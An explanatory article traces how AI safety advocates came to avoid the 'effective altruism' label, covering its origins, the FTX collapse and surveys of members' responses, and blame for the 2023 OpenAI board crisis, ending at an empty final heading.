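# Why AI safety advocates stopped calling themselves effective altruists after 2022

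## What did it mean to be an effective altruist in AI safety before FTX collapsed?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of ideas about using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with one's money and career. It began around 2009, and its early work was mostly about how much to give to charity and which organisations do the most with a donation. Over the next decade it also became a major source of people and money for AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. A growing number of AI safety advocates stopped calling themselves effective altruists after November 2022, when the crypto exchange FTX collapsed and the movement lost one of its largest donors. Others had never used the name. Telling the two groups apart requires knowing what the name meant before the collapse and who was already avoiding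 it.

### A word for a kind of person

In 2011 two Oxford organisations needed a legal umbrella: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Their directors also wanted a word for people like themselves, since the existing one was the joking "super-hardcore do-gooder". William MacAskill's *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014) quotes an email he sent that October saying that they needed a name for someone who "pursues a high impact lifestyle". In December, seventeen people voted on a name for the umbrella organisation. Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) won by a clear margin over a shortlist that included Rational Altruist Community, Effective Utilitarian Community and Alliance for Rational Compassion.

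Nobody planned for the phrase "effective altruism" to spread. MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, expected the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) to exist only on paper and thought the idea too abstract to catch on. In March 2012, the blogger Jeff Kaufman still leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving" in *A Name for a Movement?*. By February 2013, he had added a note that the community seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism".

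The phrase is older than the Oxford vote, and its earliest known uses come from people interested in advanced AI. Commenters under MacAskill's history found it on the wiki of SL4, a futurist mailing list, in January 2003, and in a single 2007 use by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field. Yudkowsky replied that using it once hardly amounted to coining it.

The EA Forum's *Definition of effective altruism* reproduces CEA's later description of effective altruism as both an intellectual project of working out how to benefit others as much as possible and a practical project of acting on the answer. In an academic paper, *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019), MacAskill wanted a definition that people with many different moral views could endorse. Under that definition, effective altruists don't have to accept utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one producing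 the most total wellbeing, though many people inside and outside the movement have assumed that they do.

### How AI risk became one of its causes

Three communities began to converge in the late 2000s, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Effective altruism*. One formed around GiveWell, which researches charities, and another around Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. The third, which was already thinking about AI, included the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning whose regulars call themselves rationalists. These communities overlapped. *I'm an EA who benefitted from rationality* describes LessWrong as one of the best places to discuss effective altruist ideas before the movement had a name. Its writer posted there in 2011 about what people later called earning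 to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate.

The philosophical bridge between charity and AI was longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a key moral priority. Effective altruists already held that a person's distance from the donor should not reduce how much that person counts. Longtermists apply the same thought to distance in time. If humanity survives, the people still to be born may vastly outnumber those alive now, so a small reduction in the chance of extinction could be worth more than a large benefit today. Anyone who accepts that, and who also thinks AI is among the likelier causes of extinction, has a reason to work on AI safety. (One can get there without the argument, by simply not wanting to die, and some people did.)

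Effective altruists disagree about whether AI was part of the movement from the start. In a forum discussion, *Focusing on helping the worst-off instead of empowering the best*, one participant says that two clusters of people, one concerned with AI and one with global health, had been talking to each other from the beginning. Another accepts those facts but says they understate an intentional pivot, because the movement's public brand was earning to give and poverty charities, and that brand was what most people who joined before 2019 signed up for. A commenter in *Neel Nanda's quick takes* who was around when Giving What We Can's Facebook group had a few hundred members recalls a focus "exclusively on global poverty".

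In a reply to Richard Ngo's 2021 forum thread *What are your main reservations about identifying as an effective altruist?*, G Gordon Worley III wrote that he had seen himself as an outsider to EA. His priority had been existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, while EA seemed to him to be about poverty and animal welfare. His reservation went away once the movement took up longtermism.

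These memories are compatible. AI people were present early, but most newcomers still arrived because of malaria nets. A LessWrong regular could therefore have worked on AI beside effective altruists for years, and shared many of their friends, without ever joining the movement.

Funding also connected effective altruism and AI safety by the second half of the 2010s. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Herb Scribner, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Axios, 2026). Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

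### Four things the label can mean

OpenAI received EA-linked money through that grant, but this did not make its staff effective altruists in any other sense. Much of the later quarrelling comes from people switching between meanings of "effective altruist", four of which are worth distinguishing.

A person may hold effective altruism's ideas, which are that one should compare ways of helping, count people impartially and follow the evidence to unfamiliar causes. A person may belong to its community, which in practice means going to its conferences, posting on its forum, and living and working with its members. A person or organisation may take money from its funders. A person may also call themselves an effective altruist in public, or let others do so without correcting them.

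Oliver Habryka, who led the relaunch of LessWrong, fit some of these and not others. In March 2021 he wrote in Ngo's thread that he was still active in the community. He evaluated grants for the Long Term Future Fund, one of the movement's own funds. But he also wrote that he held the EA identity "very much at a distance", so he would have had good grounds to object if a journalist had called him an effective altruist, even though the journalist would have had good evidence for it.

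Amber Dawn argued in *Elements of EA* (2023) that effective altruism has many elements, and that a person can take up some and leave others. A commenter disagreed, saying that the philosophy is essential and the other elements have no foundation without it. If the commenter is right, whether someone is an effective altruist depends on their ideas, and refusing the name changes little. But outsiders rarely know someone's moral philosophy. They can see conference programmes, grants and marriages, so stories about AI companies tend to rely on those. Scribner's explainer, for instance, mentions deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, and adds that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist.

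### The habit of not saying it

The source usually cited for the reluctance to use the label is Helen Toner's essay *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)* (2014), from the movement's early years. Toner argued that feminism and secularism are answers to questions, as feminism is a "yes" to whether men and women should be equal, while effective altruism is only the question of how to do the most good with the resources one has. Her first practical conclusion was that "we should try to avoid calling ourselves 'effective altruists'".

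Toner advised people not to call themselves "effective altruists", though the movement's founders had looked for that sort of noun three years earlier. Her reason was partly grammatical. Unlike "feminist", which identifies a person's view, "effective altruist" joins an ordinary adjective to an ordinary noun, so to a stranger it sounds like a boast that the speaker does selfless things and does them well. Toner thought it also invited unproductive questions, such as how much one has to donate to qualify. She suggested "aspiring effective altruist" or "member of the Effective Altruism movement" instead.

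Toner posted the essay on 16 October 2014, nine years before she became widely known as one of the OpenAI board members who removed Sam Altman. One early commenter replied that effective altruists share not only a question but also a method, which includes impartiality, humility and a willingness to compare all options. Toner answered that she would add this if she were rewriting the piece. James Fodor's *Effective altruism is an ideology not just a question* (2019) rejected her thesis but called her essay widely cited. People used the essay as a respectable reason not to call themselves effective altruists.

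The best-known figure on how many people identified as effective altruists comes from Jonas Vollmer (2021), in *Some quick notes on "effective altruism"*. Vollmer, who then ran the movement's EA Funds, reported that around half the participants at the 2019 Leaders Forum, a gathering that included key figures in the movement, said they did not. He explained a few days later in Ngo's thread that the figure came from a show of hands he had not counted, and might have been nearer 30%. The question was who accepted some labels, such as "feminist" or "atheist", but not this one, which makes the result more telling because it excludes people who simply dislike labels. Vollmer added that the people who raised their hands were not mainly from the AI safety or rationalist contingent, so rejecting the label was a habit of the movement's senior people generally, including those in AI safety.

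Ngo had started his thread to find out why, and the replies are the best record of what people said about the label before they could cite FTX's collapse as a reason.

Michelle Hutchinson, one of the seventeen voters in 2011, wrote ten years later that she did not feel comfortable saying "I'm an effective altruist", though if someone asked whether she was one, the truthful answer was clearly yes. It felt self-aggrandising, because she could not be sure that she was altruistic, let alone effective. She was happy with "utilitarian", which only describes an aim. Aaron Gertler, who edited material for CEA, tried to keep "EAs" out of everything he wrote there and nudged others to do the same. He compared the phrase to "great pianist", since anyone who plays the piano can call themselves a pianist, but calling them "great" requires a judgement of how well they play.

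David Nash did not think he had ever called himself an effective altruist. He wanted to keep his identity small, an idea popular among rationalists, who think people reason badly about anything that is part of their identity. He also found that newcomers and sceptics talked to him more easily when he didn't present EA as something people are either in or out of. Max Daniel didn't mind saying "an EA" when it was convenient, but did not want to tie his identity to one goal among several.

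Habryka's answer, given nineteen months before FTX failed, was much harsher than these, and it concerned the community rather than modesty or grammar. He thought the movement was too concerned with prestige and power. He said that making it part of his identity had left him anxious and risk-averse, because people got angry at anything that might damage its reputation. He needed at least two years of mental distance from it before he could have new ideas again.

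A thread about reservations will mostly attract people who have some, so the replies show that the attitude existed, and the reasons for it, but not how common it was. A commenter under a 2025 post by Matt Reardon later gave a similar account, recalling a strong norm against identifying as EA before FTX. The commenter said that many people working in EA areas in Britain, the commenter included, would not have used the name before 2020.

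Some members wanted to rename the whole movement. Vollmer suggested "global priorities community". On 31 August 2022, about ten weeks before FTX collapsed, someone published a forum post titled *Effective altruism is no longer the right name for the movement*.

### Where "EA-adjacent" comes from

The expression "X-adjacent" probably began with estate agents, who used it to advertise a property as close to something desirable. The linguist Ben Zimmer (2021) suggests this origin in *extremist-adjacent*, a post to a mailing list, and cites a 1989 *Los Angeles Times* article on "Beverly Hills Adjacent", a phrase sellers used for areas bordering the city.

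Rationalists had the term "rationalist-adjacent" by 2015. LessWrong's wiki page *Rationalist movement* quotes a blogger who claimed to have coined it for people who agreed with few or no rationalist positions but liked the parties and the blog posts. It is the most likely model for "EA-adjacent", because many people belonged to both circles, but a direct link is hard to prove. In March 2021 Ryan Carey asked the EA Forum for a name for the larger "EA+adjacent ecosystem". The forum's topic page *Communities adjacent to effective altruism*, last edited in April 2022, applied "adjacent" to whole groups, including rationalists, forecasters and people who study the causes of progress.

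In these early uses, "EA-adjacent" mostly described others close to the movement. People also apply it to themselves when they share ideas, friends or funders with effective altruism but do not call themselves members. After 2022, they more often used it to distance themselves slightly from the movement. By 1 April 2023 the term was familiar enough that the staff of the movement's own forum made an April Fools' joke of it, in a post called *It's "The EA-Adjacent Forum" now*.

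### Stated reasons and guesses

In his post, Reardon wrote that people who would happily have called themselves effective altruists before November 2022 started saying "EA adjacent" afterwards because the name had acquired a bad reputation. He thought the deeper cause was trauma. He may well be right about many of them, but he was inferring other people's motives, and he marked the post as "incomplete speculation".

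The first long reply came from a commenter whose reasons had nothing to do with FTX. They had become EA-adjacent "before it was cool", after telling CEA staff and others their concerns about a prominent blogger and finding the response weak.

The commenter stated a reason for their own choice. Reardon's account of other people's motives is a guess, however well he knows them, as are similar accounts by journalists, politicians and former colleagues. A stated reason is not proof either, since people can be mistaken about themselves and tend to prefer flattering explanations, but it can be compared with what the same person said and did earlier.

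If anyone now says they never liked labels, how they described themselves before November 2022 is useful evidence. Nash could have repeated his 2021 answer word for word after the collapse. Someone who introduced themselves as an effective altruist throughout 2021 could not give that answer and would need another reason for dropping the label.

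## What did the collapse of FTX change for people who used the label?

Sam Bankman-Fried was one of effective altruism's largest donors and the best-known person to have followed its career advice. MacAskill met him in 2013, when Bankman-Fried was a student at MIT, and persuaded him to earn to give by going into finance. Bankman-Fried joined a trading firm, and in 2017 he started his own, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, who had been chief executive of CEA. Effective altruists staffed and funded Alameda. TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) lists a $6 million investment from the former currency trader Luke Ding and a loan of $110 million worth of cryptocurrency from Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune with Skype and funds work on existential risk. In 2019 Bankman-Fried started FTX, an exchange where customers could trade and store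 cryptocurrency.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, with more than $8 billion of its customers' money gone. Prosecutors said Bankman-Fried, who had earned to give on a very large scale, had spent billions of that money on Alameda's trading, his own investments, political donations and charity. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

### What AI safety lost

Much of the money for AI safety came through the FTX Future Fund, part of Bankman-Fried's charitable foundation. When it launched in February 2022, the fund planned to give at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million (Fortune, 2022). A large part of that went to AI safety, though other causes also received money, including $10 million for HelixNano, a biotech start-up. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) mentions prizes at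 leading machine-learning conferences for teams that could spot dangerous behaviour emerging in neural networks.

Bankman-Fried also led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic, the AI company founded mostly by former OpenAI employees. *How FTX's collapse impacts AI* repeats a New York Times figure of more than $530 million given or promised to over 70 AI organisations. That total counts investments as well as grants, so the Anthropic stake probably makes up most of it.

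The Future Fund's team resigned on the day of the bankruptcy. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues told grantees in a statement that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had committed to. According to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute, some university researchers never received money they were counting on, while others tried to pay grants back before anyone could order them to. One researcher, Korbinian Kettnaker, had to leave his PhD at Cambridge. In a press report reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, he recalls when "this distant piece of world news and my life suddenly interlocked". Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that a year later FTX's new managers were still trying to recover donations, including $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

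Grantees therefore had reasons to be careful about what they said in public. But changing what they called themselves would not protect them from claims for repayment. The loss of FTX's money also probably left the field more dependent on Open Philanthropy, which was also linked to effective altruism, as people began to want distance from the movement's name.

People wanted distance from the label for reputational reasons, and journalists linked the collapse to AI safety almost at once. Four days after the bankruptcy, Kahn wrote in Fortune that a fair number of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute either believed in effective altruism or shared its view of AI. If the movement fell into disrepute, he wrote, AI safety research might well suffer too, because there would be less money and disillusioned students might not enter the field. Kahn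 was making a prediction, not describing anyone's motives. Still, anyone who believed him and cared mainly about AI had a reason to present AI safety as separate from effective altruism, whatever they thought of the movement.

### Anger at the fraud

The people closest to Bankman-Fried condemned him. MacAskill, who had advised the Future Fund and signed its resignation statement, tweeted about his "utter rage" and his "self-hatred for falling for this deception". He wrote that if Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had deceived people and committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community". He pointed to passages in his own books and in those of the philosopher Toby Ord that warned against doing harm for a greater good.

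On that account, disgust at the fraud gives nobody else a reason to drop the name, because the culprit had abandoned the movement's principles. MacAskill was less sure of this in *A personal statement on FTX*, which he posted the same month. People inside and outside the movement had worried for years that someone might misuse its ideas and cause harm. He had thought this speculative and unlikely, but now wrote, "I was probably wrong." If the ideas make it easier for someone to justify committing fraud, a decent person might well want to avoid the label.

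Most people inside the movement preferred the more comfortable view, as the surveys below show. Some of those who took the uncomfortable one concluded that they should stay and investigate. A later forum post, *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to financial crime*, calls Bankman-Fried "one of our own" and says that effective altruism took his money, held him up as an example and now has to account for its share in the collapse. Its writer insists that this is a matter of accountability, not public relations. Someone who thinks that way will find it hard to justify quietly dropping the label, since doing so looks like avoiding responsibility.

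### What the leaders had heard

Anger at Bankman-Fried turned into anger at the movement's leaders once people learned that some of them had heard complaints about him years earlier. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* reported part of the story in November 2022. TIME published the fullest account in March 2023, based on documents and interviews with seven people.

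In April 2018, four Alameda executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room, offered to buy him out and threatened to quit if he stayed. In a document they had prepared, they accused him of "gross negligence" and of misreporting numbers, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused to leave. The rest of the management team resigned, along with about half of Alameda's 30 employees. According to TIME's sources, Mac Aulay and others then warned MacAskill, Nick Beckstead, who later ran the Future Fund, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. At least three people cautioned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer who was with Mac Aulay just after one of these warning calls, said that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side".

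Bankman-Fried left CEA's board in 2019 but kept his standing in the movement despite the warnings. In 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill answered, "Very much so!" That year the Future Fund gave about $33 million to organisations connected with MacAskill, including $13.9 million to CEA.

Nobody has accused effective altruism's leaders of a crime, and nobody who warned them says they foresaw a fraud on this scale. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an independent investigation then under way. Ben West, who also left Alameda in 2018, responded in *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*. He first restated TIME's case in a form he thought worth answering. People who quit before FTX existed could not have known first-hand how it treated customers'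 deposits, he reasoned, so the argument has to be that what they knew of Bankman-Fried's character should have been enough.

Comments under the Future Fund team's resignation statement suggest that concerns about Bankman-Fried had spread very unevenly. Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone runs LessWrong, wrote that he had warned many of the people he worked with about Bankman-Fried's reputation for dishonesty, and that almost every leader of the movement he talked to had told him the same. None of them expected fraud. Lightcone still took Future Fund money. Habryka's policy was to accept money from people who seemed immoral to him, partly because that left other funders with more to spend elsewhere. Another commenter had asked senior people about Bankman-Fried in 2021 and learned only that early Alameda had been "a hard breakup". Bouscal remembered telling a handful of people in 2018 that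 Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell, and assumed they thought it was an exaggeration.

It is much harder to establish how many people gave up the label over this. In the discussion of Matt Reardon's 2025 essay, the commenter who proposed "leadership betrayal" as a cause argued that the leaders either knew something was wrong and kept quiet, or were incompetent for not knowing, and that a member could feel betrayed in both cases. That is a sensible guess about other people, but the commenter's own break with the movement came from the earlier dispute about a blogger. It is evidence that disappointment with leaders can lead a member to leave, but not that FTX did so in any particular case.

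### What people inside the movement reported

Within weeks of FTX's collapse, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs the movement's regular survey, collaborated with CEA on a survey about the crisis. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 people who answered in December 2022. Of these, 38% agreed that the crisis had made them less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism publicly, and 31% said they had lost substantial trust in the movement's public figures and leaders, excluding staff of FTX and Alameda. The survey preceded TIME's investigation, but Semafor's report and the forum comments were already public.

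The crisis had given 58% of respondents concerns about the movement's central organisations and 55% concerns about its community and norms. Only 25% had concerns about its principles or philosophy, and 66% said they had no such concerns. So most of the people who expected to use the name less in public hadn't changed their minds about the movement's principles.

The more priority survey respondents gave to longtermist causes, the less they agreed that they would now avoid associating with effective altruism in public. Longtermist respondents also worried less and thought the community had responded better. People who favoured global poverty and mental health showed the opposite pattern. The longtermist group includes people who work on pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and the survey mostly reached people who were at least moderately involved, so it would have missed anyone who left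 in disgust in November. But on this evidence, AI safety people who were still involved a month after the collapse were, if anything, less inclined than others to hide the connection, which counts against the idea that FTX drove them in particular away from the label. Those who hid it later may have been reacting to later events.

*Updates on community health survey results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reports a follow-up survey a year later of 398 people, conducted between 11 December 2023 and 3 January 2024. By then, 31% had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas, and 15% had temporarily stopped promoting effective altruism. Only about 6% had stopped promoting it permanently, and 2.5% had stopped donating. The 31% figure is the best available estimate of how many people dropped the label but continued the work, though the sample is small and again excludes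 people who had already left the movement. The researchers also collected the responses within weeks of the OpenAI board crisis, so FTX can't be responsible for all of the change.

Average satisfaction with the community also fell modestly. On a ten-point scale, it went from 7.26 in 2020 to 6.95 among those who answered the *EA Survey 2022* after the collapse, and to 6.77 a year later. By then, trust in CEA and Open Philanthropy had fallen slightly further too, though most respondents still trusted both.

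The movement had other scandals besides FTX. In early 2023 TIME published women's accounts of sexual harassment and abuse in the movement. Later that year former employees of Nonlinear, a group that supports AI safety projects, accused it of mistreating them, which it denied. Critics also mocked Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that the movement had acquired as a conference venue, calling it a castle. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers asked people to explain any dissatisfaction with the community, and 304 did. FTX was a very important reason for 13% of them, the OpenAI crisis for 4%, harassment for 3%, Nonlinear for 1% and the "castle" for less than 1%. More people mentioned how the movement chooses its causes, or its leadership, than all the scandals together. However, these were reasons for being unhappy with the community, not necessarily for avoiding its name.

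In the discussion under the results, the researchers compared the changes people had reported. Most of them went together. Someone who had stopped attending events was more likely to have stopped donating too, and these people tended to be dissatisfied. Dropping the word "EA" was different. It was common among satisfied and dissatisfied people alike, and slightly less common among people who had made the other changes. People who dropped it were also more likely to have temporarily stopped promoting the movement. This looks much more like a tactic than a step toward leaving the movement. Moss thought it was compatible with people fully supporting the movement but deciding that public promotion was unwise while the press was hostile.

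Many people stayed involved in effective altruism. CEA's report on 2025, *Building sustainable momentum*, describes moderate falls in engagement with CEA's programmes in 2023 and 2024, then growth of 20–25% in 2025. These figures count people who take part in conferences and courses, whether or not they call themselves effective altruists.

### Reardon's explanation

By April 2025, EA adjacency was familiar enough for Reardon to write an essay treating it as a symptom of "FTX trauma". His examples were two people at Anthropic with long-standing ties to effective altruism who had played down their knowledge of it to a journalist. He didn't mind people leaving the forum, dropping the name or talking about AI safety in secular language, but he objected to evasion when someone asks directly. He argued that a person who asks about someone's connection to effective altruism usually knows about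 it already, so a vague answer doesn't fool them and makes an innocent association look guilty. He drafted some alternative answers. In one, the speaker admits to several years of involvement and sympathy for the core ideas, then says their present work is separate.

Reardon didn't think the name's bad reputation was enough to explain why clever people were so clumsy at distancing themselves from it, so he suggested other reasons. People born roughly between 1985 and 2000 had learned to dread guilt by association, because when they were at university even a loose connection to a disgraced person could be dangerous, and any attempt to defend oneself looked like doubling down. Some had perhaps hired communications advisers, and the cautious advice they received, designed to offend nobody, made them look shifty. Others told themselves they weren't effective altruists because they had privately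 defined the term to mean overconfident utilitarians who wanted power, when the person asking only meant the people who go to the conferences and write on the forum.

Reardon thought trauma lay behind all of these. He asked readers to imagine someone who had watched a student philosophy club grow within about ten years into a global movement with more than $40 billion behind it. The movement then lost more than half of that money in two or three days, and its most recognisable figure became known worldwide as a criminal. Someone who had built their career, friendships and sense of purpose around it would naturally feel that everyone was looking at them. He thought that when respected members distanced themselves, others copied them and found good-sounding reasons afterwards. In a comment, he attributed most of the behaviour to a norm of being cagey whenever the subject came up in public,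 rather than to deliberate choice.

Reardon considered the fear wildly out of proportion because he thought outsiders were hardly thinking about effective altruism. In his view, they had cared about the business, Bankman-Fried's way of life and his political donations, and by 2025 they barely remembered FTX. FTX's spending gives this some support. The company agreed to pay $210 million for the naming rights to an e-sports team, more than the $160 million its Future Fund had awarded by September 2022. Reardon also thought that ordinary members could have done nothing to prevent the fraud and had no reason to feel guilty about it.

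The second point holds for nearly everyone except the few leaders who had received warnings. The first is weaker for AI safety. Most of the public may never have heard of effective altruism, but AI safety advocates mainly need the good opinion of donors, recruits, journalists and officials, and Kahn was telling some of those people about the connection in the same week that FTX failed. A commenter in a forum thread on MacAskill's later account, *Personal reflections on FTX*, argued that leaders had been right to follow legal advice, say little and distance effective altruism from Bankman-Fried's crimes, because the movement's reputation affects its ability "to get donations, to carry out projects, to influence policy". Even an advocate who was not traumatised could apply the same reasoning to distance AI safety from effective altruism.

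### What the replies added

Several people who replied to Reardon agreed about the behaviour but not about its cause. One commenter, who worked with PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, accepted the trauma but attributed it to watching friends panic, abandon the shared work and help the movement's enemies damage it. The commenter now identified less with effective altruism, partly because PauseAI wanted supporters who didn't share the movement's precepts. When asked, though, they always explained their connection to the movement and defended its principles, which is close to what Reardon recommended.

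The commenter who suggested betrayal by leaders also suggested "brand confusion". They compared effective altruism to Christianity, whose factions differ enormously but can only be told apart by insiders. A liberal Episcopalian might hesitate to say "I'm a Christian" to someone who has only met Mormons, because the listener will draw the wrong conclusion and there isn't time to correct it. This is a kinder version of what Reardon called a private definition. Reardon thought people redefined the term to escape an awkward question, while the commenter suggested they avoid it because listeners misunderstand it. Both can happen, and the difference is whether the speaker goes on to explain.

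In another reply, a commenter guessed that many effective altruists prefer "EA-adjacent" mainly because they want to look impartial. People discount a New York Yankees fan's prediction that the Yankees will win the World Series. Similarly, someone who argues that AI could cause a catastrophe may be more convincing if listeners don't think of them as a member of a movement known for saying so. This motive would exist without FTX, and it resembles what Nash and others were saying in 2021, but the collapse would have strengthened it by making the movement embarrassing to belong to.

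Another suggestion was that effective altruists had simply moved closer to power since 2018 and had learned to avoid saying what they thought. The commenter who raised brand confusion replied persuasively that ambitious people would use the name if it were popular. Tactics therefore explain why people avoided the name only if it also had a bad or muddled reputation.

Trauma can't explain why a few people avoided the label. One had become interested in effective altruism about a year before, well after the collapse, and announced at their first meetup that they would never publicly call themselves an effective altruist or a rationalist. They agreed with many of the core principles but expected strangers to picture a keen reader of blogs with a job in tech or finance. A reader of Reardon's newsletter had discovered the movement through the FTX scandal, which led him to an old blog by Caroline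 Ellison, Alameda's last chief executive. He had since taken CEA's introductory course and was giving 5% of his income to effective charities. He had serious doubts about utilitarianism and didn't expect ever to attend a conference, so he called himself "adjacent", by which he meant that he was moving towards effective altruism.

The survey results suggest that betrayal wasn't the main reason people dropped the word, because dissatisfied people weren't far more likely to drop it than satisfied ones. Betrayal better explains why a smaller number stopped going to events or gave up on the movement's projects. Reputation, confusion about the term and the wish to seem impartial could each explain why the 31% kept promoting the ideas under other names, but the survey results aren't enough to tell which of them did.

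Strategic reasons for dropping the label may be impossible to separate from concern about status, even in one person. A commenter who sometimes used "EA-adjacent" listed four possible reasons: they pictured the typical effective altruist as more hardcore than themselves, part of their brain was always tracking status, they worried about future jobs, and they thought the person they were talking to might find them more likeable or persuasive without the label. They could tell themselves that they were being strategic, to get someone to care about AI safety or to protect their organisation from the next scandal, when the movement's low status was really the main reason. If many people are like this, asking them why they dropped the name will tend to produce the strategic answer, because it is more flattering and they may well believe it.

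## Why was effective altruism blamed for the OpenAI board crisis?

On 17 November 2023, a year after FTX's bankruptcy and two weeks after Bankman-Fried's conviction, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Four days later it agreed to take him back. In between, investors, commentators and parts of the press decided that effective altruists on the board had acted on their beliefs about AI, which tied the label to a second scandal. The directors said they had stopped trusting Altman. Most of what has come out since, some of it under oath, supports them, though their distrust was partly about safety.

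### Five days in November

OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, an arrangement meant to keep investors from being in charge. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had three members who worked at OpenAI (Altman, Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever) and three independent members (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley). Three other directors, including LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, had left earlier that year. By then the board had arguably tilted away from corporate interests, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

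Removing Altman required four votes, a majority of the board, and Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley cast them. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that they no longer had confidence in him.

Brockman quit the same day. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and two days later replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft, the largest investor, announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI department, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter calling on the board to resign, as Good Morning America recounted. Sutskever signed it too. When Altman came back, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo kept his, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him as new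 directors.

Platformer reported that Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement. Toner had been at Open Philanthropy before she joined a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, and in 2014 she had advised people not to call themselves effective altruists. Neither Sutskever nor D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, had a known role in the movement, so only half of the votes against Altman came from people with known ties to it.

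### How the blame formed

The board didn't say what Altman had been less than candid about. Instead of an explanation, there was "chaos, speculation, and gossip", according to The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*. Many people were following the news, and they were angry. A day after the firing, *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman’s firing the biggest tech scandal* (Lichtenberg and Ivanova, 2023) reported comparisons with Apple's dismissal of Steve Jobs.

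Vinod Khosla, who describes himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" in an op-ed for The Information. He wrote that by misapplying it they might have delayed benefits such as free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. He also mocked Toner's job title as one that gives people a false sense of understanding how entrepreneurs innovate. Khosla had money in OpenAI and believed that founders should run their own companies, so he would probably have opposed the board's decision whatever its motive. He also attributed effective altruism to the board as a whole, though two of the four directors had no known connection to it.

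Others also used religious language. The Nation's headline used the phrase "keepers of the AI faith", and The Wall Street Journal ran a story about a "fervent belief" that had split Silicon Valley. Farrell (2023), in *What OpenAI shares with Scientology*, wrote that, judging from the reporting, "it was God, not Sex, that lay behind Altman's downfall". Farrell quoted a New York Times passage about McCauley's and Toner's ties to the rationalist and effective altruist movements. Those ties were real, but they show only where the two women had worked and whom they knew, which doesn't establish why they voted as they did.

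The coverage kept bringing up FTX. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the OpenAI "meltdown delivered another blow to the movement", weeks after a court had convicted Bankman-Fried, the movement's most prominent backer. Semafor's article, headlined "The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy", also mentioned him. When one effective altruist searched the web for "Effective Altruism OpenAI", the top five results were articles from Bloomberg, the Journal, Wired and Semafor, and a Reddit thread proposing that effective altruists had taken over OpenAI. All five mentioned FTX, though on Reddit only the top comment did. Mentions were less consistent on Twitter, where one person searching for the movement's name had to read 36 posts to find a mention of FTX, while another found three in the first ten. These samples are tiny, and any journalist introducing effective altruism to newcomers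 was likely to mention its most famous donor. Still, many readers must have learned about both scandals at once.

Some OpenAI executives saw effective altruism as a problem before the board fired Sam Altman, so they already had an explanation when the crisis came. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had been discussing board member Helen Toner on a Slack channel that included Sutskever, and had said that the real problem was effective altruism and that the company needed to get rid of its associations with it. One reader's reconstruction dates this discussion to about two days before the firing. Toner had annoyed the executives in October with an academic paper that criticised OpenAI and praised its competitor Anthropic.

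Altman and his allies also tried to sway opinion during those five days. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley later testified that directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". The New Yorker reported in 2026 that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, who was helping Altman get his job back, had sent a journalist negative information about the board. Altman's allies had reason to welcome the story about effective altruism, but none of this establishes that they started it.

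A few critics thought the ideologues were on the winning side. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* describes the outcome as a nonprofit "defanged by a conspiracy of extremely rich people" and a victory for "effective accelerationists", who want companies to build AI as fast as possible. In December, Robison (2023) described Silicon Valley as dividing into accelerationists and "doomers", who fear that AI could destroy the world. Anyone who saw the crisis as a battle between those camps needed a name for the losers and could use "effective altruists".

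### The reasons the directors gave

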